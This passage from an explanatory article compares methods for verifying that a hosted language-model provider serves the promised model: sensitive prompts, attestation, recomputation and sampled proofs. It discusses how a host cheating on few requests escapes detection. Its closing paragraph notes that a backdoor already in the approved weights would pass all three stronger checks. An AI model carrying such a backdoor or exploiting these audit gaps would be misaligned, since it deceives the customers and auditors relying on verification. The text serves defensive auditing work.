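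Guo and colleagues' guarantee applies to a host that wants to save money or bill for more tokens, cheats on at least 10% of requests and can't distinguish the auditor from other users. It doesn't cover hosts that would accept higher costs to serve a different model. If the host in the example cheated on only 1% of requests, its chance of failing during a whole month would be below 1%. *IMMACULATE* therefore suits a customer who suspects cost-cutting better than one who fears sabotage aimed at a few people.

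### What each method asks of the host

| Method | What the host has to do | Main cost | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive prompts | Answer ordinary requests | Finding the prompts, then 5 to 500 short requests per check | The model hasn't changed in a way that these prompts reveal |
| Attestation | Run public software on protected hardware | 3% to 15% of throughput in one test | The protected machine loaded weights with the stated hash |
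| Recomputation | Accept the customer's seed and disclose the sampling procedure | A reference copy of the model and one pass over each checked answer | The checked answers fit the reference model and settings |
| Sampled proofs | Commit to a model, record every answer and prove some of them | Up to 1% of throughput, plus slow proofs | The host doesn't deviate on a large share of requests |

Attestation gives the most complete evidence about the weights if the hardware is sound. Of the three stronger methods, recomputation needs the fewest resources for a customer who already runs an open model. Sampled proofs are the most promising option for a closed model on hardware that doesn't support attestation, but only if the host agrees to keep the records and produce the proofs. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many auditing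 methods rely on privileged access that hosted services don't provide. Customers without such access can only query the model.

Even the stronger methods need a trustworthy reference. Attestation compares hashes, recomputation uses a copy of the model, and sampled proofs start from a published commitment. If the approved weights already contained a backdoor, the deployed model could pass all three.
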